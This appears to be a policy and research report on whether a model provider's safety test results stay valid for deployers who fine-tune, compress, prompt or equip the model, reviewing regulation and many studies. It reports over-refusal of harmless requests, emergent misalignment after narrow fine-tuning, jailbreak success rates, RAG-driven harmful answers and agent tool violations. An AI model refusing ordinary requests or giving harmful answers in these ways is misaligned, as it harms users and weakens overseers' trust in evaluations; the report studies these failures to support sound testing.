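Under the FedRAMP Authorization Act of 2022, once a cloud service has a FedRAMP authorisation (now called a certification) at a given impact level, agencies must presume that its security assessment is adequate for their own use at that level or below. According to OMB's memo *Modernizing the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP)* (2024), usually cited as M-24-15, the presumption lasts only while the cloud company keeps up the required monitoring. The memo dates from the previous administration, but the presumption is in the statute.

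An agency can overcome the presumption in two ways. It can show a "demonstrable need" for more security than the existing assessment covers, for example because a law on its use requires extra controls. Or it can find that the documents are "wholly or substantially deficient" as a basis for a decision. If it does the extra work and issues a new authorisation, it must record what was wrong with the old package and tell FedRAMP.

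The presumption covers only the assessment. A senior official at the agency must still authorise the agency's use of the service and take responsibility for the risk. The agency must also do its share of the work on hybrid controls. OMB told FedRAMP to maintain material for each service that sets out who is responsible for which controls and what a customer can inherit. Many cloud companies provide this information as a customer responsibility matrix, a table that marks each control as the company's, the customer's or shared.

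Suppose the service hosting the three deployers' model has an authorisation at the moderate level. The presumption then covers the meeting summaries, rated low, and the benefits chatbot, rated moderate, but not the claims agent, rated high. The benefits agency may still authorise the service for the agent after adjusting the controls, but it has to justify that decision itself. Impact level also limits which outside evidence FedRAMP accepts in place of a new assessment. OMB wanted FedRAMP to recognise other security certifications mainly for low-impact services, and for higher levels only where the two sets of requirements matched well enough.

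Agencies have good reason to trust each other's FedRAMP assessments by default. Without that presumption, every cloud company would face the same questions from each customer. By 2024, agencies had reused authorisations hundreds of times across more than 300 services. But the presumption covers only security assessments, so it does not apply to a finding that a model refused 98 of 100 harmful requests. Extending it to such findings would also be hard, because FedRAMP assessors work from a common set of requirements, whereas AI providers mostly choose their own safety tests.

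### What an audit report leaves to the customer

Companies that sell online services often give their customers a SOC 2 report, which contains an independent accounting firm's opinion on the company's controls. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants sets the rules for these reports. The report always covers security and may also cover availability, confidentiality, privacy and the accuracy of processing. A Type 1 report assesses whether the controls were well designed on a given date. A Type 2 report also assesses whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months.

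The auditor's conclusion can depend on controls that only customers can carry out, which the report lists as complementary user entity controls. A typical one is removing the accounts of employees who leave. The auditor assumes that customers do this and does not check. If the benefits agency forgets to cancel a former employee's access key, that person could read claim files even though every statement in the provider's report is correct.

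Customers also have to check which companies and dates a report covers. A firm that sells a chatbot may rent the model from a supplier, and its auditor can leave that supplier out of the report. If so, the customer needs a second report from the supplier. The period a report covers also ends on a fixed date. Companies sometimes send a "bridge letter" to cover the months since, but this is the company's own statement, which no auditor has tested.

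A provider could attach a similar list to a safety evaluation. For the 98 refusals, the provider might require the deployer to keep the provider's filter on, and to avoid retraining the model or writing standing instructions that tell it to answer everything. A deployer could check each requirement in an afternoon.

### Components built on written assumptions

ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronic systems in road vehicles, has a method for developing parts without knowing which car they will go into. Engineers normally start with a function such as steering, work out what could go wrong, and derive requirements for each part. A chip maker that sells to twenty carmakers can't do this, so it develops the chip as a "safety element out of context". It writes down assumptions about how a car will use the chip and which safety requirements the chip will have to meet,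 then designs and tests the chip against them.

The company that builds the chip into a steering unit has to check those assumptions against its own design. Suppose the chip maker assumed that a separate circuit would cut power to the motor within 10 milliseconds of an error signal, but the circuit in this steering unit takes 50. The chip maker's test results are still correct, but they do not show that the steering is safe. The steering company must work out the effect of the longer delay and then change the chip, the circuit or the rest of the unit.

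The chip maker also has to assume how dangerous a failure would be. ISO 26262 grades hazards from A to D by how severe the injuries could be, how often drivers are in the situation, and how well they could control the car. A chip developed for grade B doesn't come with enough evidence for a steering function at grade D. Similarly, a safety evaluation that a provider designed for office assistants doesn't give a deployer enough evidence for an agent that suspends payments.

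The US Federal Aviation Administration has a comparable scheme for reusable software components, such as an operating system that several aircraft share. Its 2004 guidance lets a component's developer reuse approval evidence from one aircraft to the next. For each objective in the aviation software standard, the developer states whether the company installing the component can take full, partial or no credit for the work already done, and what that company still has to do. Work on the software's internal design may earn full credit, but the installer usually has to rerun tests that depend on the aircraft's own computer.

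Partial credit suits safety evaluations better than a yes-or-no decision about whether to rely on them. For the claims agent, the agency might give nearly full credit to the provider's tests of whether the model can help design a weapon, since nothing in the agency's files would add to that ability. It might give partial credit to the refusal test, because the agency's standing instructions differ from the provider's. It would give no credit to a chat-only test as evidence of whether the agent obeys instructions hidden in a claim form.

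The first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket failed in 1996 because of an unchecked assumption in reused software. Its navigation software came from Ariane 4 and worked only if a value related to horizontal speed fit into a 16-bit number. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed much faster, so the value overflowed, the main and backup navigation units both shut down, and the rocket broke up about 40 seconds after the start of the flight sequence. The official inquiry found that nobody had tested the navigation system against Ariane 5's flight path.

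### Dividing the work in the AI Controls Matrix

The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix, a voluntary set of controls in 18 domains, applies cloud computing's division of duties to AI. Version 1.1, released on June 22, 2026, has separate guidance for each kind of organisation that handles an AI service, and how much an organisation can inherit depends on which kind it is.

The control on independent assessments is much less demanding for organisations that only use a finished service than for those that build applications on top of models. Under Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026), organisations that build applications should hire qualified independent assessors at least once a year and after significant changes, and concentrate on how the model connects to other software, on checks of inputs and outputs, and on protecting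 users. Under Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026), a customer should obtain the provider's audit report, look for gaps that matter to its own use, and raise any concerns.

An agency that buys a finished meeting summariser is only a customer. The benefits agency built its claims agent, so it is also an application provider and should arrange its own assessment, however good the model provider's audits are.

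Customers still have some checking to do. The Cloud Security Alliance advises them to:

- set up a way to validate suppliers' claims, such as results on robustness and bias
- track whether the provider has fixed critical audit findings, and whether the fix deals with the risk to their own use
- ask for a new list of the service's components after a major model update
- negotiate contracts that cover changes to the service and include a right to audit

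The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) tell auditors to confirm that independent assessments covered the provider's systems for training and running the model, and to look for documents describing what has changed since the previous version. A deployer with access to those documents could judge much better which earlier test results it can still rely on.

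The matrix does not specify how a customer should validate a claim about robustness, and it lets each organisation decide, based on its view of its own risks, how often to run assessments beyond the yearly minimum. A small agency renting a hosted model may also have little chance of getting the right to audit a company with millions of customers.

### What EU model providers must tell builders

The EU AI Act makes some of this sharing compulsory. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider of a general-purpose model must give anyone who plans to build a system on it:

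- the model's intended tasks and acceptable use policy
- its architecture, size, and types of input and output
- instructions and tools for integrating it
- the type and origin of the data used to train, test and validate it, and how the provider selected them

This list includes the data used for testing but not the test results. Providers must document their evaluation results for the EU's AI Office and national authorities, which can ask to see them, but builders have no equivalent right. The Act's list is only a minimum, though, and the documents must let builders understand the model's capabilities and limitations. An agency that handles claims in Spanish could reasonably argue that it can't understand the limitations without separate results for Spanish.

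Providers of open-source models may be exempt from sharing these documents unless the model has systemic risk. The Commission has been able to fine model providers since August 2, 2026, but providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 into compliance.

A builder can also take a model outside the scope of earlier tests without altering it. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) gives the example of a company that licenses a general chat system and uses it to rank job applicants. (CERRE is a Brussels think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft.) The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system because the purpose has changed, even though the software is the same. General-purpose systems usually have no original conformity assessment for a particular purpose, so the company has no tested baseline to compare its use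 with.

Draft guidelines from May 2026 may push providers to state more precisely what their systems are intended for. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the Commission would consider a system marketed as broadly applicable to be intended for high-risk uses too, unless its provider excludes them. Many providers will probably exclude them. If the benefits agency's provider does so, the agency would at least have a warning that the provider's tests were not designed for its claims agent.

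### The one-third criterion

The Act does not specify when a modified model, such as a retrained one, becomes a new model with a new provider. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which are not legally binding, whoever modifies a model becomes the provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission (2025) treats it as an indication of such a change if the modification took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

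Modifiers often don't know how much compute was used to train the original model. If they can't estimate it either, they use a fixed figure instead. For a model with systemic risk, this is a third of the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24. For any other general-purpose model, it is about 3.3 × 10^22, a third of the guidelines' rough cut-off of 10^23 operations for calling a model general-purpose. A modifier that passes the threshold must document its changes. If the original model had systemic risk, the modifier must also notify the Commission and do its own assessment of the modified model's risks, because the Commission considers that the first provider could not have foreseen them.

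Very few deployers will come near the one-third threshold. Training compute grows roughly in proportion to the amount of data, so this invented example compares amounts of data instead. Suppose the provider trained its model on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The benefits agency retrains it on 10,000 old claims of 1,000 tokens each, going through them three times, for a total of 30 million tokens. That is one part in 500,000 of the original training, so the agency could do more than 160,000 times as much before it reached a third.

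Below the threshold, responsibility is unclear. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the Act doesn't oblige a modifier to tell the original provider what it changed, and the guidelines don't settle who should update the documents. Orrick suggests that providers require modifiers by contract to disclose their changes. It is also unclear whether many small modifications count together towards the threshold. The agency's retrained model could therefore have no published test results, because the provider tested the model before the agency retrained it.

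### Does compute track changes in safety?

The Commission chose compute as a sign of general change in a model, and there is only a loose connection between that and safety. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the Commission's research service, concluded that nobody can link measures such as compute to changes in behaviour without experiments on each method of modification. They give several reasons to expect a poor match:

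- Quantisation, which stores a model's weights with less numerical precision to make it cheaper to run, can change behaviour, but compute is not a meaningful measure of it.
- Low-rank adaptation trains a small set of added numbers and leaves the original weights alone. It costs far less than retraining the whole model, so the same compute can produce very different amounts of change.
- Adding skills or knowledge to a model is much harder than removing them.
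- A model's tendencies can shift while its capabilities stay the same.

Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) warn in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* that companies that modify models can compromise their safety features, and even a small amount of retraining can be enough.

Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer to measure behaviour directly. They propose scoring the original and modified models on four broad cognitive abilities and adding up the absolute differences. If the scores went from 4, 5, 3 and 4 to 4, 4, 3 and 4.5, the distance would be 1.5, and regulators would have to decide how large a distance makes a new model. But a model that used to refuse 98 harmful requests out of 100 and now refuses 60 could have the same four scores, and so a distance of zero. They suggest adding tendencies to the profile of scores but leave that to future work. They also doubt that anyone will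 soon be able to calculate in advance how much a given amount of retraining could change a model, so a provider can't yet promise that its test results will still hold after retraining up to some limit.

The one-third criterion is still a sensible way to decide who must file paperwork with the Commission, since it is fairly easy to apply and spares small companies. Deployers should not use it to decide when to retest. The benefits agency should rerun the refusal test after any retraining.

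### The conditions these schemes share

Together, these schemes suggest six conditions for relying on an inherited result, though none imposes all six in full. The table lists them as questions the benefits agency could ask about the provider's 98 refusals before counting those refusals as evidence for its claims agent.

| Condition | Question for the benefits agency |
|---|---|
| Same item and version | Did the provider test the version that the agent runs now, with the same filter and settings? |
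| Stated scope | Which harms, languages and kinds of use did the 100 requests cover? |
| Verified assumptions | What did the provider assume about deployers, and has the agency checked that it is true here? |
| Current evidence | When did the test take place, and have new attacks or incidents appeared since? |
| Independent assessor | Who wrote the requests and graded the answers, and who paid them? |
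| Access to the evidence | Can the agency read the requests, the grading rules and the two failures? |

The last question matters because the score of 98 would be the same whatever the two failures were. A benefits agency would have little reason to worry if both were requests for a fireworks recipe, but it would have serious concerns if both revealed someone's personal details.

Each condition can be stricter for systems with higher impact. ISO 26262 requires assessors to be more independent as the hazard grade rises, and an agency could do the same. It might accept the provider's own tests for meeting summaries but ask for an outside evaluator's results for the claims agent.

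The agency should check that the test covered the exact version it uses, because two versions can legally count as one model and still refuse very different numbers of requests. The European Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the start of its main training run, including updates after release, as part of one model's life.

A component can also stay the same while its inputs change. CERRE describes a hospital where one AI system scores patients' surgical risk and another, on the ward, uses the score to decide how readily to raise an alarm. The first system's provider recalibrates it, following a plan declared in advance, and the scores become more accurate for elderly patients. Although nobody has changed the ward system, it may now receive scores outside the range its provider tested, and it could miss patients who are deteriorating.

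## Do safety results survive changes to the model's weights?

The provider's test result, 98 refusals out of 100, came from the original model. It could still be a useful guide to a copy that the benefits agency retrains on its old claims if retraining left refusals unchanged or weakened them by a predictable amount. In the experiments below, attack success rose by about 2 to 9 percentage points on average after retraining, but some models became much safer and others much less safe.

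### Ways to change a model

- Fine-tuning continues a model's training on new examples, such as old claims paired with the officials' decisions. Some providers let customers fine-tune a hosted model without giving them its weights.
- Merging combines the weights of models that share a design, for example by averaging them. A developer might merge a model that is good at Spanish with one that is good at legal questions.
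- Compression makes a model cheaper to run. Quantisation stores each weight less precisely, and pruning sets the least important weights to zero.

Deployers can merge or compress only models whose weights they can download. The resulting model may refuse more or less often than the one the provider tested.

### Why harmless examples can weaken refusals

In 2023, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two harmless, general collections of questions and answers. Both models gave more harmful answers afterwards, as Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) recount in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. Other researchers later saw the same effect after training a model on school maths problems.

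In the explanation that Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) offer in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, a model learns about harmful subjects early, from the text it first trains on, and later safety training teaches it to refuse harmful requests. They argue that the step from recognising a harmful request to refusing it depends on a small part of the model near its output, which further training easily disturbs.

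The models initially refused almost every harmful request. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, attacks succeeded up to 85.7% of the time, while accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%. Researchers measured how strongly the models favoured words that begin a refusal over words that begin a helpful answer at each layer. In the fine-tuned model, the signal for refusing still grew through the layers, but the signal for answering grew earlier and ended up stronger. Copying internal states between the safe and fine-tuned versions showed that the final layers largely determined whether the model refused.

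This would explain why the damage is easy to undo. A few safety examples restored refusals, and making the answer start with a refusal phrase cut attack success by 50% without retraining. *LSSF* (2026) similarly found that the part of the weights associated with safety stays largely unchanged during fine-tuning. Other researchers dispute that safety and ability occupy separate parts of a model.

Guo and colleagues fine-tuned on the training examples that conflicted most with refusing, on those that conflicted least and on a random selection, and refusals collapsed to a similar degree each time. This suggests that an older explanation, which blames a few unusual examples that push the weights in a direction that conflicts with refusing, is incomplete. Screening out those examples may therefore not be enough for the agency to prevent the collapse.

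The content of the examples does matter in another way. Fraser and colleagues had Llama-3.2-1B answer the Alpaca and Dolly questions itself, then fine-tuned it on its own answers. The resulting model was much less harmful than one fine-tuned on answers written by people, so unfamiliar material seems to damage safety more than the process of fine-tuning does. That is a concern for the benefits agency, which wants to fine-tune because the model doesn't yet decide claims as its officials do.

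### The average and the spread

In *SafeGene*, Wang, Kou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models with 1.5 to 9 billion weights on four everyday tasks, including sorting news stories and judging whether a review is positive. Each run used 9,000 examples. The average attack success rate on three sets of harmful requests rose from 32.21% to 39.91%.

The average hides large differences between models and between tasks. Averaged over the four tasks, attack success rose by only half a point for GLM-4-9B but by about 13 points for Qwen3-1.7B. For Qwen3-1.7B, it rose by 25 points after the model learned to judge reviews and by 6 points after it learned to tell whether one sentence follows from another. In three of the 20 combinations of model and task, attack success fell slightly.

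Developers' own fine-tunes vary even more. *NeST* (Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten that anyone can download, using 1,000 prompts written to get around refusals. On average, the attacks succeeded 44.5% of the time against the original models and 53.8% against the fine-tuned versions.

In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) audited versions of two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B. They chose well-documented fine-tunes, some deliberately unsafe, so their sample doesn't represent all the fine-tunes people share. The table leaves out one of their Llama models, which had not yet been instruction-trained.

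| Study | Fine-tuned models | Average change in attack success | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 20, made for the study | +7.7 points | −3 to +25 |
| Behrouzi and colleagues | 10, publicly shared | +9.3 points | −8.4 to +32.3 |
| Han and Takahashi | 11, publicly shared | +1.7 points | −18.5 to +14.2 |

Adding nine points to the provider's figure to allow for the safety lost in fine-tuning is not a reliable substitute for testing the fine-tuned model. For the ten models that Behrouzi and colleagues tested, this estimate would have been within eight points of the true figure for eight models and off by 17 and 23 points for the other two.

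The provider's scores also wouldn't have helped a deployer choose between models, because the ranking reversed in the modified versions. Phi-4-mini had an attack success rate of 25.7%, against 40.5% for Llama-3.2-1B. A version of Phi-4-mini fine-tuned for reasoning in Chinese reached 58.0%, while Vikhr, a Russian-language version of the Llama model, fell to 32.1%. Han and Takahashi also found Vikhr safer than the original, so its improvement probably wasn't an artifact of one test.

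The purpose of a fine-tune is a poor predictor of its safety. In Han and Takahashi's audit, a version of Qwen3-1.7B trained on harmful data had an attack success rate less than 3 points above the original's, while the rate for a version for writing code was more than 13 points above it. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that the medical model UltraMedical was consistently safer than the general model it came from, while three other medical models, Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe, were less safe than theirs.

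A model with a lower attack success rate may also refuse more harmless requests. The safest fine-tune in Han and Takahashi's audit, a Qwen model for operating software tools, had an attack success rate 18.5 points lower than the original model's, but it refused harmless requests about 30 points more often. A benefits chatbot that behaved like this would refuse to answer many people's ordinary questions.

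### When the score moves and the model hasn't

Some of the spread comes from chance. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned two models on the Alpaca and Dolly datasets, repeating each run five times with a different random seed, a number that determines chance details such as the order of the examples. They sent each resulting model 440 unsafe requests. Harmfulness rose substantially in every case, but by different amounts. After four passes through the Dolly data with the same settings, one copy of Llama-3.2-1B fulfilled 73% of the requests and another fulfilled 82%.

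Repeating the test on a single model also gave different scores, and these varied more for the fine-tuned models than for the originals. The benefits agency should therefore run the test several times on the exact copy it will deploy, not on a trial version trained in the same way.

A bad safety score may also mean that a model has stopped making sense. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on five datasets and measured accuracy and coherence along with safety. After fine-tuning on multiple-choice science questions with one-letter answers, Qwen-8B often responded to harmful requests with single letters too. The grading model marked 35.8% of its responses as harmful, up from 6.8% before fine-tuning, although many were just stray letters that could not have helped anyone.

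The claims agent could end up in the same position if the agency trained it to answer only "pay", "suspend" or "refer". The agency would then learn very little from a standard refusal test. Vishnubhotla and colleagues suggest rewriting safety questions in the format of the task, which also matches real use better. They cite work showing that models may answer harmful requests they would normally refuse when the requests are posed as multiple-choice questions.

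Their results are also the best evidence that fine-tuning can be fairly harmless. Safety generally worsened during the first two passes through the data and then recovered. By the end, the two models with 8 billion weights were about as safe as when they started, and Qwen-4B, which began with a high rate of harmful answers, had improved. Only Llama-1B became more harmful on average. But Fraser and colleagues saw no recovery, so a deployer can't assume that longer training will restore safety.

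Fine-tuning can appear to make a model safer on one test and less safe on another. After fine-tuning on maths problems, Llama-8B gave harmful answers much less often than the original model on one set of unsafe requests, but more often on another. If the provider used one set and the deployer used the other, the difference between their scores would not reliably show the effect of fine-tuning.

### Compression

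Many deployers quantise a model, check that its answers are still good, and put it to use. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested whether that check is enough to show that the model is still safe, using six models of up to about 7 billion weights and 45 compressed versions of them. In ten of the 45, answer quality held up or fell only slightly while the refusal rate dropped by 11 to 68 percentage points. The 68-point drop was in a version of Llama-3.2-1B whose quality score had risen.

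A provider's safety result is much more likely to survive light compression than heavier compression, at least for direct requests to small models. Seven of the ten bad cases were among the 11 versions made with AWQ and GPTQ, two common methods that store weights in four bits. Refusal rates changed by less than 3 points, by the main grader's count, in the 16 versions that used the mildest formats, which store about five to eight bits per weight.

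A model's overall score can also barely change while many of its individual answers do. According to *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026), earlier researchers found that quantisation switched 5% to 13.6% of a model's answers between right and wrong, although overall accuracy fell by less than 2%. *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026) tested three models for stereotyping and found that 6% to 21% of the questions they had answered without bias received biased answers when the models were reduced to three bits per weight.

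Pruning, which removes some of a model's weights, can change how it refuses requests abruptly. In models that handle both images and text, *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that refusals changed sharply as the share of weights removed went from 30% to 50%, while four-bit quantisation preserved refusals better. A deployer that had tested a version with 30% of its weights removed could not safely assume that a version with 50% removed would behave similarly.

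Examining a model's internals was a poor substitute for testing its behaviour. Kadadekar compared the internal direction associated with refusing before and after quantisation and found it almost unchanged in every version he checked, including those that had stopped refusing. Han and Takahashi found only a weak connection between that direction and the damage from fine-tuning. A simpler screen, based on changes in how refusals were worded, flagged all ten of Kadadekar's bad cases and cleared 23 of the 45 versions. He calibrated it on the same models, so it needs recalibrating before use on other models.

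### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

Besides weakening refusals, fine-tuning can make a model give harmful answers to people who don't want anything harmful. Betley and colleagues (*Nature*, 2026) trained GPT-4o to write computer code with security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, including advice to use violence to make quick money. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and have since produced it by training models on incorrect medical and financial advice.

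Replications have found that training on flawed code misaligns fewer models than the first results implied. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open models with 8 to 671 billion weights. It compared each model trained on flawed code with a copy trained on secure code, to separate the effect of the flaws from the effect of fine-tuning. Only two of the 12 became misaligned with both random seeds, and each had more than 200 billion weights.

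They also found that the misbehaviour came late in training, after the model had mostly learned the task. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping training early prevented the misbehaviour while keeping at least 90% of the new skill.

In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), by contrast, found no clear connection between a model's size and how much it misbehaved after fine-tuning on bad data. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 sets of bad data and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (the worst possible result). The models' averages ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. Ministral had also lost ability, which may account for part of its score, and the training method may have had little effect on Qwen3.8-27B because of its unusual design. The researchers ran each combination of model and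 data only once, so their figures don't include the chance variation that Fraser and colleagues measured.

The eight questions many researchers use to detect emergent misalignment can miss it. After training on flawed code, the eight models scored an average of zero on those questions, but their average discrimination score, measured separately, rose by 0.18. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, also reproduced emergent misalignment but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the training data. An apparently rapid recovery after corrective training largely disappeared once they accounted for response length.

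It may become possible to predict which models are at risk. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity before narrow fine-tuning to predict how well it would score on particular questions afterward. This requires access to the model's internals, which a deployer of a hosted model doesn't have.

For the benefits agency, the quality of the old decisions matters most. For 12 of their 13 data sets, Domingues and colleagues also trained control models on the same questions with good answers, and these models hardly changed. If the agency wrongly denied many of its old claims, however, those decisions could resemble the bad advice in these experiments. Officials can check a sample of the decisions before training. They should also test the trained model with ordinary questions, because the provider's 98 refusals measure only how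 the model responds to harmful ones.

### What repairs cost

Researchers have developed dozens of ways to restore safety after fine-tuning. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeTune*, a software library for comparing them, sort the methods by when they act and what they require:

- Patching the finished model takes seconds but needs its weights and those of one or more reference models.
- Protecting safety during fine-tuning needs the training data and control of the training process, and takes hours.
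- Unlearning trains the finished model against harmful content, so someone has to collect examples of what it should forget and what it should keep.
- Steering changes the model's internal activity while it runs and leaves the weights alone.

A deployer that fine-tunes a hosted model through the provider's service usually can't do any of these itself, but it can still test the fine-tuned model and ask the provider to repair it.

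The SafeGene repair extracts a reusable safety module from one pair of models, using 3,000 safety examples, and then adjusts it to each fine-tuned model with a few more examples. It reduced average attack success from 39.91% to 28.44%, below the original models' 32.21%, with almost no loss of accuracy. But it didn't return every model to its original level. Qwen3-1.7B, fine-tuned to judge reviews, still had an attack success rate of about 39% after the repair, against 29% before fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues also tried SafeMERGE, which repairs a model by merging selected layers, on Qwen2.5-7B. On two of the tests, SafeMERGE reduced attack success from 47.5% to 37.8%, and SafeGene reduced it to 33.8%.

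NeST finds the small groups of neurons most involved in refusing and retrains only those. In the ten public fine-tunes, average attack success fell from 53.8% to 0.8%, and no model stayed above 1.6%. The repair also narrowed the spread between models, which is the strongest evidence here that one score could represent many fine-tunes. However, each model needs new safety training. The training and test prompts also came from the same collection, although only the test prompts were written to disguise their intent.

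Other repairs are less reliable. Vishnubhotla and colleagues tried SafeLoRA, which adjusts the changes made by fine-tuning to fit the model's original safety training. With Llama-8B and maths problems, the safest setting cut harmful answers from 6.9% to 2.5% but reduced accuracy from 68% to 50%. Another setting cut harmful answers to 3.2% and kept the accuracy. With Qwen-8B and science questions, SafeLoRA reduced accuracy and raised harmful answers from 5.7% to 6.6% at one setting and 9.7% at another. Han and Takahashi's patch needs no training and works for every fine-tune of the same original model. On average, it restored more safety than the Llama models had lost, but with the Qwen models it involved sharper trade-offs between safety and both ability and willingness to answer harmless requests.

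Repairs can also hide a problem. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes work in which three common remedies reduced emergent misalignment overall, but particular prompts, some of them harmless, still triggered it. Schreiber and Goldstein saw something similar with early stopping. Their early-stopped copy of Qwen3-235B seemed well behaved until they used adversarial prompts, which made it behave much like the fully trained copy.

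A repair is therefore another change that calls for a test. Before release, Seth and colleagues' library scores the repaired model on the same tests as the damaged one and separately counts refusals of harmless requests. The agency should add prompts that weren't used in the repair, including some that resemble the agency's own training data. Wang and colleagues tested only single text requests and warn that longer conversations, other languages and the use of software tools need further study. A claims agent that reads Spanish forms and can suspend payments would need its own tests even after a successful repair.

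## Do safety results carry over when only the surrounding system changes?

All three deployers rent the hosted model, and most customers of such services never change its weights. They write standing instructions, connect documents and software tools, and open the product to their own users. The 98 refusals came from the same weights, but the provider probably tested the model without any of these additions.

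Neumann and Singh, in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, argue that testing each part separately misses how the parts affect one another. In their example, an employee tells a company's mental health chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed." A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines, a separate service classifies the case as a crisis, and the company receives a formal report about ordinary stress. Every part could have passed its own tests. Each organisation usually sees only the parts it runs, so nobody may be able to notice the error. The paper reports no experiments, but other researchers have measured what happens when one part changes at a time.

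### System prompts

*Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026) describes the system prompt, a model's standing instructions, as product teams' main control over the model, though companies rarely publish their system prompts.

A new system prompt can change a model's refusal rate by making the model better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, or just by making it more likely to refuse any request. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separated these effects by sending the same requests to 13 models under eight kinds of system prompt. Let H be the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and F the share of harmless ones. The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle.

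- The ability to tell the two kinds of request apart is d′ = z(H) − z(F).
- The reluctance to refuse is c = −½[z(H) + z(F)].

System prompts mainly changed c, which averaged 0.30 under prompts that stressed refusing and 0.55 under prompts that stressed answering. All 13 models had a higher c under the answering prompts. Changing the prompt had little effect on d′, which differed greatly between models.

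Suppose the provider's model refuses 98% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones, and the benefits agency's prompt raises c by 0.25 without changing d′. The model would then refuse about 96.4% of harmful requests and 6.3% of harmless ones. Fewer pensioners would be refused needlessly, but the share of harmful requests the model answers would rise from 2% to about 3.6%. A deployer can anticipate this trade-off only if the provider publishes both refusal rates.

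Three of the 13 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, answered only 28 to 30 requests each because of cost, so the evidence for the strongest models is limited.

Deployers may also choose the temperature, a setting that controls how much a model's answers vary. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that refusals were most consistent at a temperature of zero and that testing each prompt only once misjudged 7.6% of prompts. A provider's test at zero could therefore miss failures that appear in a product set to a higher temperature.

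### Retrieved documents

Many products use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which searches a collection of documents and gives the model the most relevant passages along with the user's question. RAG reduces invented facts, so one might expect it to make a model safer.

An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, sent 5,592 harmful questions to 11 models, with and without five paragraphs from Wikipedia. Adding the paragraphs markedly changed the behavior of eight models, mostly for the worse. The share of unsafe answers from Llama-3-8B rose from 0.3% to 9.2%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet remained very safe.

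Harmful documents explained little of the increase, since 94.7% of the sets of paragraphs contained no harmful answer. Sometimes a model put harmless material to a harmful use, such as turning a passage about police tracking vehicles by GPS into advice on evading pursuit. Models also added their own knowledge, despite instructions to use only the documents.

In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) asked five open models 346 harmful questions under four conditions, controlling which documents the models received. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly.

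| Model | No documents | Documents containing the answer | Documents on the same topic only | Random documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7 | 74.9 | 8.7 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4 | 41.3 | 4.3 | 0.3 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0 | 90.7 | 18.8 | 0.9 |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4 | 41.0 | 12.7 | 3.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9 | 82.9 | 17.3 | 2.3 |

A correct answer isn't always harmful, but separate ratings of harm were also highest when the documents contained the answer. Documents that were only on topic left three of the models about as safe as before, or safer. This partly conflicts with An and colleagues, who found that safe documents made models clearly less safe. The two studies tested different models, and the earlier study's screening may have missed paragraphs that contained part of an answer.

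For the benefits chatbot, the contents of the agency's own files matter most. Public leaflets about deadlines probably add little risk, but internal guidance on which claims attract a fraud check adds more, because the model can now give fraudsters information it didn't have before.

The provider's scores help somewhat in choosing a model. An and colleagues found that the ranking of models from safest to least safe stayed mostly the same when the models were given documents. In the later experiment, Phi and Llama were the safest both without documents and with documents that contained the answer, but Qwen went from third safest to least safe.

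### Tools and autonomy

Refusal tests usually score what a model writes, but the claims agent can do harm by suspending a payment. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) reports no violations when models could only write text, and violation rates as high as 85% when they were given the same prompts and tools.

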